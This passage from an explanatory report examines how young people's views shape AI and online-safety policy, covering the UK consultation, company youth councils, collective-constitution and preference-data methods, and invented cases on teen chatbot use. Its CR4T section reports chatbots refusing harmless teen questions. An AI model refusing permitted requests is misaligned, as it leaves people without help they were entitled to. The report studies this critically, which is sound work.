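The government did consider young people's views on the ban. DSIT acknowledged that many of them opposed it, but replied that the current system was failing them and that "a reset was needed". In June it had argued that the risks of social media outweighed the benefits, and that companies had wasted many chances to make their platforms safer. It also answered young people's two main objections. Some said a ban wouldn't work, and the government offered stricter age checks and research by Ofcom, the regulator, into how children get around them. Some said a ban would take something away and give nothing back, and the government offered more money for clubs, sport and the arts. Teenagers may find these answers unconvincing, but they can see and dispute them.

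The government gave a weaker answer to the most popular alternative to a ban. According to Savanta, participants at several of the seven youth events independently suggested separate versions of existing apps for younger users, with stricter content rules and no direct messages. DSIT said it wanted more services designed for under-16s, but did not explain why a well-regulated junior version of Instagram would be worse than a ban.

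The timing also invites suspicion, since ministers announced the ban 20 days after the consultation closed on 26 May. However, officials used an AI tool called Consult to sort the written answers to the full questionnaire, and they had already run it on about the first 12,000 responses halfway through the consultation. Ministers therefore had enough time to read a summary and reach a decision, but little time to reconsider a view they already held.

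On chatbots, young people and adults mostly wanted similar things, which makes it hard to say whose views affected the decisions. Parents, young people and children's charities all supported the ban on sexualised chatbots for under-18s, and it might well have happened even if nobody had consulted teenagers. The government did not ban chatbots that act like friends, partly because a simulated person can help a child practise a foreign language. It chose breaks to limit attachment while preserving such uses.

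The published results don't show that young people specifically asked for breaks. The government plans to decide how long and how frequent the breaks should be with experts, including a panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner. Teenagers could still help with this decision. A compulsory pause may be harmless during a French lesson, but it could be cruel just after a girl has told the chatbot that she is hurting herself. Someone who has had that conversation might think of this sooner than an expert on screen time would.

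The promise on AI literacy is the clearest example of why a match between children's requests and policy should not be counted as influence. Participants at the events wanted schools to teach how algorithms work and how to spot misinformation. From September 2026, schools in England had to teach critical thinking about AI and the dangers of deepfakes as part of relationships, sex and health education. But in June DSIT described the guidance on this teaching as already updated and said that schools could already follow it, so the consultation was not the reason the children got what they asked for.

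The best evidence of influence comes from a trial that ran alongside the consultation. For four weeks, about 300 teens aged 13 to 17 had either a 15-minute daily limit on each app, no social media apps, an overnight curfew, or no new restriction. Teens and their parents found the curfew the most workable, and the government chose a version of it for 16- and 17-year-olds, who will be able to switch it off. The trial was closer to testing a product than to asking for opinions. It gave officials a result they could use, which may be why its influence is easier to trace than that of anything participants said at the events.

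### Labelling: ignored, or dealt with elsewhere?

Illingworth was right that the July response never mentions labelling. It doesn't mention watermarks or provenance either, and the June statement mentions none of the three. The nearest passages are about teaching children to recognise AI-generated content themselves, though the children had asked for a law that made companies responsible for identifying it. Illingworth also found nothing about two of the children's other worries, AI that spreads extremism and the water used by data centres. None of the 23 members of the House of Lords who debated AI and children in October called for labels either.

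Elsewhere, however, ministers were working on labelling. A ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, apparently from March 2026, announced a taskforce to propose best practice for labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report due in the autumn. A minister's written answer of 8 June, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), repeated the plan. The government therefore had a plan for labelling before it published either stage of its reply to the consultation, though "best practice" is much weaker than the legal duty the children wanted.

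However, it failed to tell them. The July response could have explained in one sentence that a taskforce was looking at labels and when it would report, or that ministers had decided against a law because edited photographs would be too hard to define. Either explanation would have shown a 13-year-old from Newcastle that somebody had read her proposal. If ministers had refused it and given a reason, she could have challenged that reason. Without a reply, she has to guess whether officials disagreed with the proposal, forgot it, or never saw it.

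### What the next government did

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister before ministers had put any of these measures into law, and the culture department took over announcing the policy. The department's fact sheet, updated in September, still listed protections from chatbots and mandatory breaks among the planned measures.

In December the new government went ahead with the ban, which will take effect on 26 May 2027. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) announced the regulations and promised more by May on contact with strangers, livestreaming, overnight curfews and features that people can use without an account. That list did not include chatbot breaks or labels. The government may still introduce them separately, but it has given young people no date for either.

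In July, DSIT said it would keep explaining its reasons, publish clear information about the changes, and work with youth organisations while it drafted the detailed rules. It also published a version of its response for young readers. These are good practices, and the drafting stage leaves real decisions open. But part of the stated aim was that "young people feel part of this decision", which officials could achieve with good communication alone. A teenager who feels part of a decision she could not affect is in much the same position as the children on Hart's conference panel.

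### What companies report about their youth councils

Technology companies have run youth councils for years. Microsoft picked 15 American teens for its Council for Digital Good in 2017, TikTok set up a global youth council in 2023, and Snap chose 18 teens for a council on digital well-being in 2024. The companies have mostly publicised the members' discussions, open letters and safety advice to peers. These activities may do some good, but outsiders can't tell from them whether, for example, Snap ever changed a setting because a council member objected to it.

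A few claims are more specific. TikTok said that its council would help redesign the Youth Portal, a set of safety pages for teens. These pages are part of the product, but a much less important part than the feed that keeps teens watching. Meta has said that design workshops with teens and parents helped shape its parental supervision tools. Parents and outside experts also contributed, so it is hard to tell which decisions the teens influenced, or what they asked for and didn't get. It is just as hard to tell from OpenAI's statement that it works closely with teens.

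Companies have understandable reasons for saying so little. They don't want competitors to read their plans, they have to protect the teens' privacy, and they may worry about lawsuits. If a youth panel warned in March that a feature made people dependent, and the company released it in April, a state attorney general could use the minutes against the company. That risk gives a company an incentive to keep its records vague, or to ask teens only about things that can't embarrass it.

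An outsider has no particular reason to assume that the teen councils influenced a company's decisions. The teens work for the company, often for little more than the experience, and the company chooses them, sets the agenda and decides what to publish. This doesn't show that the councils are useless, because product teams may change their minds after a good session and never write about it.

### What students wrote when they held the pen

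In July 2026, 98 American high school students wrote their own policy on AI in schools. The blogger rawveg describes in *Handed the Pen, Students Chose Restrictions* how one or two students from each state met for a weekend in a full-size replica of the US Senate chamber in Boston. They drafted a bill called the STUDENTS FIRST Act in subcommittees, amended it together and passed it by 82 votes to 16.

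The bill has no legal force. AASA, an association of school superintendents that helped to organise the weekend, published the full nine-page text. One of its five sections is for everyone, and the other four are for students, parents, teachers and administrators. Its first provision is that any organisation that sells generative AI to public schools "must address all known biases" in it and tell its customers about them. The students wrote fifteen provisions for themselves, more than for any other group.

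These students did not vote for whatever would make homework easiest, as adults sometimes fear teens with real power would. Campbell McHenry, a junior from Mississippi, told NPR that without an AI policy, students would stop learning and "use it as a brain".

The students were not typical, though. Most were in their last two years of school, and all were willing to spend a summer weekend on legislation. Adults had also chosen the subject and the format, and a mock Senate encourages people to write laws. A student who thought schools should mostly leave AI alone would have had less to do there. The weekend is good evidence that teens can draft and agree on a detailed policy, but weaker evidence that American teens want restrictions.

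AASA said it would send the bill to its members, who include more than 10,000 school leaders. Many of them were writing AI policies at the time, so the students had a better audience than most youth councils get. Whether the students had any influence depends on what those leaders do with the bill. If a district copies the clause on bias into its next contract, for example, people will be able to trace it to the students' text.

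### Is poor consultation better than none?

Laura Lundy's model demands much more than a chance to speak, but her paper *In Defence of Tokenism?* (2018) argues that the fear of tokenism can also do harm. Adults who worry about consulting children badly may decide not to consult them at all. Children have a right to be heard, so avoiding consultation is not a safe choice, and an imperfect attempt may be better than none. Officials who have met children once may also find it harder to leave them out next time, and the children learn how decisions are made and whom to complain to.

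Critics often object that consultation can make a decision look fairer than it was. Arnstein made this complaint about citizens' committees in 1969, and reproduced a French student poster that conjugated the verb "to participate" but ended with "they profit". In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and her colleagues warned of "participation-washing" by technology companies. On this view, a company that flies a dozen teens to its headquarters, changes nothing and publishes the photographs is harder to criticise than one that never asks teens anything. The teens may also conclude that speaking up is pointless.

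The British consultation supports both sides. Savanta recorded and published what the children at its events wanted, so Illingworth could contrast their demand for labels with the government's reply, which made ignoring the demand embarrassing. But ministers also cited the 14,000 "children" who had taken part when they announced a ban that most young people had not asked for. The foreword to the July response describes what parents and children wanted, then says, "We listened and we acted".

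Lundy's defence of flawed consultation seems to work well only when the organiser leaves a public record, which other people can use even if the organiser doesn't. If the consultation is private, the organiser gets the credit and nobody can check what the children said. Lundy has pressed for children to get feedback that is full, friendly, fast and followed up, so she would presumably not defend a company that kept their answers private.

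### How an outsider could check

To judge whether a consultation mattered, a journalist or parent can start by checking when it took place. Teens who are shown a rule a week before launch can at most correct its wording. The organiser should also have said in advance which parts were open to change. For example, a company can honestly tell teens that the ban on sexual role-play is fixed but that they can help change how a refusal is worded.

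The organiser should also publish a list of what the children asked for, including the requests it disliked. Ideally the children would check the list before publication, because adults can soften a demand without meaning to. The organiser should then answer each main request by adopting it, adopting part of it, refusing it and saying why, or passing it to someone else and saying whom. By this test, the British government did fairly well on the social media ban but failed on labelling. OpenAI has not published a list of teens' requests, so nobody outside the company can apply the test to it.

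An outsider should also ask what would have happened without the consultation. The lessons on AI were already planned, and adults wanted the ban on sexualised chatbots as much as young people did. The most convincing evidence is a draft that changed after children saw it, in a way that the organiser or other adults had resisted. For example, persuading a company to shorten conversations that it profits from would be much stronger evidence of teens' influence than persuading it to change a colour scheme.

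It matters who chose the children. An organiser can report how it recruited them, how many had never sat on a council before, and whether a representative survey gave similar answers. It can also leave them free to disagree publicly. If a teen has signed a confidentiality agreement, she can't tell anyone that the company left out her main objection.

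## How could children's views be built into a model's behaviour?

A developer could ask children to propose rules for a chatbot, compare its replies or look for its mistakes. The developer could then use the results to write the model's specification, train the model or test it. AI companies and researchers have tried these methods mostly with adults. Only a few projects have involved young people, and in most of them adults or other AI systems still judged which replies were safe.

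### What developers have tried with adults

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to write rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, and included nobody under 18. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the answers became a *constitution*, a list of principles for training a model. During training, an AI system picks whichever of two replies fits a principle better, and the developer adjusts the model towards the chosen replies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the separate choices of many paid raters.

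Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. A statement supported by 90% of each group would score 0.81, while one supported by 95% of one group and 30% of the other would score about 0.29. This score, called *group-aware consensus*, makes it hard for a large group to impose a rule that a smaller one dislikes. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The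 lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The models did equally well on tests of language and maths, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct way to measure how far the model followed the public's constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows a specific principle.

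The researchers' choices also affected what went into the list. For example, they removed the suggestion that AI should report illegal activity, because a new principle cannot give a model the means to report it. A teen's suggestion that a chatbot should alert a school counsellor might be removed for the same reason, even though the company could build that feature.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* also warns that the process involves a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the groups' support protects the smaller of the two, but not a minority too small to form its own group. Fifty teens among a thousand adults would probably be such a minority.

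A different approach is to collect people's ratings of AI answers and publish them for anyone to use. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. The researchers checked that all participants were over 18. Each person described in their own words how an AI should behave, then held about six conversations, some on a controversial subject or something important to them. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Every rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so developers can check how the results depend on who took part.

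Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, reanalysed what the PRISM participants had written. Truthfulness was the most popular value, but only 49% asked for it, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. They disagreed about how human a chatbot should seem, and they often distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do if asked. Raters can't express that distinction by choosing the better of two replies, so a teen who wants a chatbot to be businesslike by default but warm on request can't convey that preference this way.

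OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the public's preferences with the company's own rules, the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible replies to each and explaining their choices. They did not have to read the Spec. A model then ranked the same replies according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

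OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not check the final proposals with the participants. It says participants had to read English but gives no minimum age, so it is unclear whether any were under 18. It also concedes that participants judged each issue in isolation, for instance judging erotica without considering children's safety. Their answers are therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot should do for a 14-year-old, even if they accurately reflect what adults want for themselves. OpenAI has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind.

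### What researchers have tried with young people

Teens had the most say in the workshops that Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran for *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*. Seventeen participants aged 13 to 17 tried to get an image generator, Google's image search and its search suggestions to produce something wrong, objectionable or harmful. Some knew things that a professional tester might not. A girl who crocheted noticed that the stitches in a generated garment were not real stitches, and another recognised that a picture showed the wrong species of shark. Two teens at separate tables tested the slang term "brain rot", which one of them chose because only people her age used it.

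The teens then wrote reports on the problems they had found, rating each one's harm from 1 to 5, explaining who might be hurt and suggesting a fix. The teens therefore decided what counted as a problem, although the researchers later sorted the problems into categories. Whenever a teen recorded in the activity log that the AI had failed, the researchers agreed. This is good evidence that teens can audit AI, but none of the three tools was a chatbot, and spotting a bad picture of a shark is easier than judging whether a month of friendly conversation has gone too far.

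*YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used young people's conversations with chatbots, but adults judged which were risky. Eleven teens and four people aged 18 to 21 shared 344 chats they had had with ChatGPT, Character.AI and other services. Three researchers split the chats into 3,999 short exchanges and labelled each one safe or risky. Because the real chats contained few examples of some risks, the researchers also had AI models write thousands of conversations between imaginary young people and chatbots. Three AI models checked these conversations, and the researchers checked a sample. The final dataset had 12,449 exchanges, about two-thirds of them synthetic.

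Yu and colleagues used most of the data to train a safety filter, also called YouthSafe, and kept the rest to test it. It caught 89% of the risky exchanges, while the best existing filter caught 66% and OpenAI's moderation tool caught less than 5%. The comparison favours YouthSafe because it was trained on the same researchers' labels, while the other filters were trained on different definitions of risk. Even so, OpenAI's tool missed more than 95% of what three specialists considered risky, so it is probably missing a lot that matters.

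But a teen might not have agreed with all the labels. In one exchange, a young person told an AI character that they hoped to marry a girl, and the character replied that this was dreaming big and that it could happen if they kept putting in the effort. The researchers labelled the reply as undue influence because it might encourage unrealistic expectations, and they counted it as a mistake when YouthSafe did not flag it. Many teens would probably have called the reply nice. The researchers agreed closely when they labelled the same exchanges, but this shows only that three adults had a similar idea of risk.

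Young people had no direct part in CR4T, the method that rewrites refusals and unsafe replies. An and colleagues took its rewriting rules from the American Psychological Association and from research on adolescent health. They tested it on 2,052 replies from four models, of which their automatic checks classed 237 as refusals and 25 as unsafe. CR4T turned about two-thirds of these 262 replies into safe answers that were helpful enough not to count as refusals. It succeeded with 96% of one model's problem replies but only 34% of another's. Rewriting every reply left more refusals than rewriting only the problem ones.

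AI systems also evaluated the replies. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled them safe or unsafe, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 rated how suitable and constructive they were for teens. An and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard was not designed for this age group and that they have not tried CR4T with real adolescents. In Yu and colleagues' test, a version of Llama Guard caught only 8% of the risky exchanges, so the original replies may have included more than 25 unsafe ones. The results suggest that fewer refusals are possible, but they don't show that a 15-year-old would find the rewritten replies any better.

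Another option is to ask professionals who know children in trouble. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) showed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners a set of chatbot replies. The practitioners thought that some replies that looked appropriate could still leave a young person worse off, and that a chatbot should lead young people to human support instead of replacing it. Their judgements can help decide whether a reply is safe, but they are not evidence of what a young person would have wanted to read.

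Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found the same shortage of testing across the field. For most of the risks, researchers had only proposed safeguards. They had built few and evaluated fewer, often by measuring technical performance instead of whether anyone was better protected.

### Recruiting teens

If a developer wants teens to help decide whether its chatbot may act like a friend, the easiest teens to find may be unlike those the decision affects most. Solyst and colleagues advertised at community centres and through after-school science and technology programmes, and said that no experience was necessary, but most of the teens who came were girls and most had already studied computing.

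Requiring parental consent can make the sample even less representative. In the YouthSafe study, the researchers asked parents for consent first and then the teens. This is a sensible way to protect a 13-year-old from agreeing to something she doesn't understand. But Cha and colleagues point out that the children at highest risk are the least likely to take part in research that needs a parent's permission. A boy who talks to a chatbot because he is afraid of his father is unlikely to ask him to sign the form. He may also say less if he thinks his father will hear about it.

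The developer could ask practitioners about boys like him. But practitioners mostly meet children with serious problems, and may know little about those who enjoy a friendly chatbot without trouble. The developer could also work through a youth service he already trusts. Either way, it should report which children it failed to reach, because a vote among the rest does not represent them.

Solyst and colleagues left out children under 13 because the tools in their workshops had a minimum age of 13. A chatbot company has the same reason to exclude them, and may not want to admit that they use its product. But it could show an 11-year-old printed conversations and ask for her views without giving her an account.

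Pay can also affect which teens take part. The workshops paid teens $10 an hour, while the practitioners got $75 for an interview of about an hour. Low pay favours teens who don't need a weekend job, but higher pay might pressure a teen from a poor family into taking part in something that upsets her.

### Choosing scenarios and discussing them

Ranking replies, as OpenAI's participants did, would suit teens better than reading a long specification. The developer could write a message from a 14-year-old who has been left out of a trip by her friends and asks whether the chatbot is her friend. In three different replies, the chatbot might decline to discuss it, explain kindly that it is a machine, or say "Of course I am". A 13-year-old could compare these replies in a few minutes.

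The message has to sound like a 14-year-old wrote it, however. Cha and colleagues criticise existing safety tests because AI-generated prompts often read like an adult's idea of a child. Teens could correct the wording or bring their own examples. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 adult researchers to keep a "misalignment diary" for two weeks before a workshop. Participants noted when an AI's reply did not fit the situation, what they had wanted and what they did next. A similar diary kept by teens could reveal problems that adults might not think to ask about.

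It would also contain very private information about the teen who kept it and about other people. If a girl asks a chatbot how to help a friend who has stopped eating, her chat reveals the friend's secret as well as her own. In the YouthSafe study, teens chose which chats to share, and the researchers removed identifying details. Solyst and colleagues told teens not to enter personal information and did not record the whole session. These precautions are worth taking, but they lose information. Teens who choose what to share will probably leave out the conversations that embarrass them most, which may be the ones the developer most needs to see.

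Some scenarios could upset the people judging them. The adults who labelled the YouthSafe chats were volunteers with relevant training. They knew what kind of material to expect, could stop at any time and had contact details for counselling services. Teens would need at least as much support. The developer could also avoid showing them the worst material, since a question about tone rarely requires a graphic example. Adults would then have to judge the most serious conversations, with advice from teens about how the replies sound.

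Adults can influence the answers by explaining the subject. Halfway through their workshops, Solyst and colleagues gave the teens a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI. The share of prompts about race, gender, occupation and other aspects of identity rose from 11% before the lesson to 48% after it. The teens may have learned to notice a problem they had missed, or they may have worked out what the researchers were looking for. The workshops had no comparison group, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

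A lesson about emotional dependence just before a vote on friend-like chatbots could have a similar effect. Leaving the lesson out would not be neutral either, because teens need to know about the risk to weigh it. The developer could ask for teens' views before and after the lesson and publish both sets of answers. It could also have two adults who disagree about such chatbots write the lesson together.

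The teens should then have time to talk. Participants in Anthropic's project voted on one another's statements but did not discuss them, and Huang and colleagues suggest that discussion might have produced more considered views. In the youth workshops, one teen asked the image generator for a "future president" shortly before an election and found that it favoured one candidate. Others became curious and tested political prompts too. Following one another's lead like this helps a group find errors, but before a vote it could sway the result, so each teen should also answer privately.

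### Turning the answers into rules or training data

Suppose most of the teens say the chatbot "can be nice but shouldn't pretend", and somebody has to turn that into specification text. Huang and colleagues had an easier task when they changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". "Shouldn't pretend" is harder because it could mean that the chatbot must not claim to have feelings, or that it must not sound affectionate at all. A drafter who dislikes warm chatbots might choose the stricter reading without noticing. The safest check is to show the teens both versions, with a sample reply for each, and ask which one they meant.

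OpenAI tried two ways of drafting rules from people's answers. In one, a researcher read the answers and proposed changes. In the other, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and tested its own proposals. The researcher realised that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. Automation saves work when thousands of people take part, but a company consulting a few hundred teens could have someone read every answer. Teens often hint at things or use slang, so the drafter may need their help to understand their answers.

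The developer could skip the drafting and train the model directly on the teens' ratings. This avoids attributing to them things they didn't say, but the ratings leave out their reasons. One teen may reject a reply because it is cold and another because it is fake, and the training data would record the same choice for both. The model might then learn to avoid the reply without learning what to say instead.

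Collecting enough ratings from children is also a problem. The YouthSafe filter caught 89% of risky exchanges when its training data included synthetic conversations, but only 67% when the researchers left them out. A developer with ratings from forty teens would likewise be tempted to add AI-generated data, and the teens' ratings might become a tiny share of the total. A written rule avoids this because the developer can apply it to any number of training examples. The ratings would still be valuable for testing, which takes far fewer examples than training.

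### Testing the model and reporting back

A rule that the teens approved may still produce replies they dislike. The developer could invite them back to look for failures, as the teens in the auditing workshops did. They might find that the model never says it has feelings but ends every conversation by asking when they will return. The developer should also include some teens who didn't help draft the rule, because those who did may be inclined to think it works.

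Teens couldn't tell from one afternoon whether the rule protects anyone. For a friend-like chatbot, the developer would want to know whether regular users still see their friends several months later, and whether they find it hard to stop using it. That requires following real users, with their consent, and comparing them with similar teens who use a different version. If the developer has good reason to think one version is harmful, it shouldn't give that version to teens just to complete the comparison.

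Most of the teens in the workshops wanted their reports to go to the people who built the AI. Some suggested grouping similar problems, ranking them by harm or letting the public vote on them. One doubted that companies would act, because "they just want money". A developer could answer that doubt by telling the teens and the public which reports led to a change.

### An invented vote with three possible winners

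Even if every step goes well, the developer still has to combine the answers. In the following example, which uses invented figures, teens and parents consider three rules for chatbots that act like friends, and each person may support more than one.

| Rule | Teens in favour | Parents in favour | Average, with the groups weighted equally | Support in the less favourable group | Pooled vote, 54 parents to every 14 teens |
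|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to act like a friend | 40% | 90% | 65% | 40% | 80% |
| Allow it with reminders and breaks | 70% | 65% | 67.5% | 65% | 66% |
| Allow it freely | 75% | 15% | 45% | 15% | 27% |

If the developer counts only teens' views, it allows friend-like chatbots freely. If it gives teens and parents equal weight, it requires reminders and breaks. It reaches the same result if it scores each rule by its support in the group that likes it less, then chooses the rule with the highest score. If it pools everyone, with 54 parents to every 14 teens, it refuses to allow friend-like chatbots. That is roughly the ratio of parents to children that the British government reported in its 2026 consultation.

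The same answers produce different results depending on how much weight teens get. Pooling the votes gives teens only 21% of the weight because more parents answered, though it may look the most neutral method because every person counts once. With a weighted average, refusal wins whenever teens have less than about 45% of the weight. Reminders and breaks win between 45% and 91%, and free use wins only above that. Under equal weighting, the compromise of reminders and breaks therefore wins narrowly. If parents' support for reminders fell from 65% to 59%, refusal would win instead.

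The method from Anthropic's project also ranks the compromise highest, if the developer treats teens and parents as the two groups. Multiplying their support gives 0.36 for refusal, 0.455 for reminders and breaks, and 0.11 for free use. All three scores are well below the project's cut-off of 0.723, so none of these rules would have entered the constitution. A rule would pass if, for example, 86% of each group supported it. The method is good at finding principles that nearly everyone accepts, but it would leave a disputed question like this one to the developer, or to whatever the model had learned from its other training.

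Polis sorts people by their votes, so it might not separate teens from parents. It could group cautious teens with cautious parents, and the results would then not show how teens as a whole had voted. A developer that wants to protect teens' influence has to define the groups by age before counting the votes.

The figures also don't measure how strongly people feel. They count a parent who mildly prefers refusal the same as one whose son stopped seeing his friends, and a teen who thinks free use would be fun the same as one who has nobody else to talk to. Ratings on a scale, like those in PRISM, would record some of this, but people use scales differently, and anyone who knew how the developer would use the ratings could exaggerate.

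Whoever writes the options also influences the result. Many teens who supported free use might have preferred a chatbot that is warm but never calls itself a friend, if that had been an option.

### The safety minimum, and who sets it

A developer can also set a safety minimum, a set of rules that apply however people vote. It would presumably ban sexual role-play with children and instructions for self-harm. The minimum removes options before anyone counts the votes. If it requires a friend-like chatbot to remind teens that it is a machine, free use is no longer an option. Reminders and breaks then win by 70% to 40%, even if only teens vote. If the minimum forbids chatbots from acting like friends to teens at all, refusal is the only option left. Teens could still help word the refusal, but they would have had no say in the important decision.

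For ChatGPT, OpenAI sets most of the minimum. Its August 2026 rules for teens already forbid the model to imply that it has feelings or to encourage emotional dependence, which probably excludes free use. Public input is also least likely to change such rules. In its collective alignment work, OpenAI said that it would be less willing to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy, and no user can override the under-18 safeguards. This makes sense for instructions on self-harm, which should not depend on who votes, but it is less obviously right for a ban on saying "I missed you", about which sensible people disagree.

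Legislators also set part of the minimum. California's law on companion chatbots requires companies to give regular reminders to users they know are minors, no matter how many teens voted for unrestricted use. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill, would go further by banning AI companions for minors, leaving refusal as the only option for the products it covers.

A company could misuse a safety minimum by deciding what belongs in it after seeing teens' votes. To prevent this, it could publish the minimum before the consultation, with a reason for each rule, and ask teens whether anything is missing or goes too far. It would not have to accept their answers, but teens might well want to add protections, such as a ban on designs that pressure them to keep chatting.

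The safety minimum can also limit what parents can choose. The practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed judged a reply partly by whether it would leave a young person worse off, and a refusal can do that to someone who already finds it hard to ask for help. If a chatbot declines to be a lonely girl's friend, the minimum could therefore require it to ask how she is and help her find someone to talk to, even if 90% of parents would be satisfied with a plain no.

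## Who should decide when the claims conflict?

Who should decide depends mostly on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. A 16-year-old has a good claim to choose how a chatbot helps with his homework, but a much weaker one to keep a life-threatening illness secret. Parents have a strong claim to know about the illness, but a weak one to stop their child from learning what other people believe. The four cases below are invented, but the product rules and the evidence are real.

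### An eating disorder that a teen wants to hide

A 15-year-old tells ChatGPT that she has been making herself vomit after meals for two months. She asks it not to tell her mother, whose account is linked to hers.

The chatbot can't honestly promise her secrecy. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers check signs of disordered eating and may then notify a parent. But the girl can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the notifications. Her mother would learn that she had unlinked them, but not why.

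The girl wants to control who knows about her body, and may have good reason to think her mother would panic. Her mother could take her to a doctor and notice if she got worse, which a chatbot cannot do. OpenAI may have to answer for the consequences if it knows about the illness and tells nobody.

If OpenAI keeps her secret, she may well go untreated. Stadler, Moessner and colleagues (2025), in *Why Young People With Eating Disorder Symptoms Do Not Seek Help*, screened 9,796 young people in Germany and found 1,273 with substantial symptoms, 77.3% of whom had not sought professional help for any mental health problem. Anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any mental disorder, and late treatment tends to work less well.

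If OpenAI tells her mother, other girls may decide to confide in nobody. The best evidence for this worry is a 1997 experiment, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*. Each of 562 Californian high school students listened to a recording of an appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. Hearing either promise raised the share willing to discuss sex, drugs or mental health from 39% to 46.5%. The share who would go back to the doctor was 72% after the complete promise, 62% after the promise with exceptions, and 53% after no promise.

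The exceptions put some students off, but a doctor who told students about them still seems to have done better than one who said nothing. That is a reason for a chatbot to explain its alerts before a teen confides in it. However, the students were only imagining a visit to a doctor, and the study is almost thirty years old. In another American survey, *Confidentiality in health care*, 25% of 1,295 high school students said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out.

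It is less clear that secrecy would bring girls with eating disorders into treatment. Stigma, shame and denial are common barriers, and a girl who doesn't believe she is ill has little reason to see a doctor, even privately. Stadler and colleagues tested 21 possible predictors of seeking help, but not fear of parents finding out. They also needed parents' consent, which probably kept out some of the teens most afraid of their parents. In their review, *Help-seeking attitudes and behaviours among youth with eating disorders*, Nicula, Pellegrini and colleagues (2022) write that little is known about how these young people look for help.

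None of these studies tested whether alerts make teens confide less in a chatbot. Many teens could be affected. *One in Five Adolescents Uses Chatbots for Mental Health Advice*, in Psychiatric News, reports that about one in five American adolescents uses chatbots this way. The figure comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, in which McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) say they think a chatbot's privacy may help young people avoid stigma, but see a risk if no trusted adult or health professional knows about it.

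On this evidence, OpenAI has a good case for alerting a parent when a girl is in physical danger, as this one may be. It could tell her before it alerts the parent and, unless the danger is immediate, give her a day to speak to her mother herself. The case for an alert is weaker if she has only skipped a few lunches. For less serious situations like that, the psychology experts in Yu, Cao and colleagues' *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) generally preferred an offer of professional help. Clinicians would have to decide when skipping lunches becomes dangerous.

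### A chatbot that acts like a friend

A 14-year-old boy who has just changed schools wants his chatbot to use his nickname, ask about his day and say that it enjoys talking to him. OpenAI's rules for teens probably allow the first two but not the third, because it implies that the chatbot has feelings. His parents would prefer him to join a football club. The company might earn more if he kept talking to the chatbot.

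His claim is stronger than the girl's, because the conversations are mostly his own business and he can change the tone back tomorrow. But any harm would probably build up slowly, so he might not notice it in time to change his mind.

Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, argues that teens learn from the friction in real relationships. If a friend looks bored by a story or takes offence at a joke, a teen has a reason to behave differently next time. A chatbot that is always available and usually agrees provides fewer such reasons. She cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs, disabilities or certain health conditions. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that research on the effects of these products lags behind their use. She works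 at everyone.ai, which has advised OpenAI on its teen policies.

If the developer gives the boy what he wants, he gets some comfort during a hard few months and may put less effort into making friends. If it refuses, he may join the club or move to a companion app with weaker safeguards, and nobody has good figures on which is more likely.

With so little evidence, a limited and reversible choice is easier to defend than a complete ban or complete freedom. The developer could let the boy make the chatbot warmer while keeping the rule against claiming feelings. One adult in Yu and colleagues' study praised Microsoft's Copilot for seeming emotionally perceptive while keeping a healthy distance. The rule may disappoint him, and the developer should be ready to change it if long-term studies show that warmer chatbots do teens no harm.

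### A parent who locks Study Mode on

A mother turns on Study Mode for her 16-year-old son after finding that he copied an essay. He objects that he already understands his maths and only wants to check his answers before his supermarket shift.

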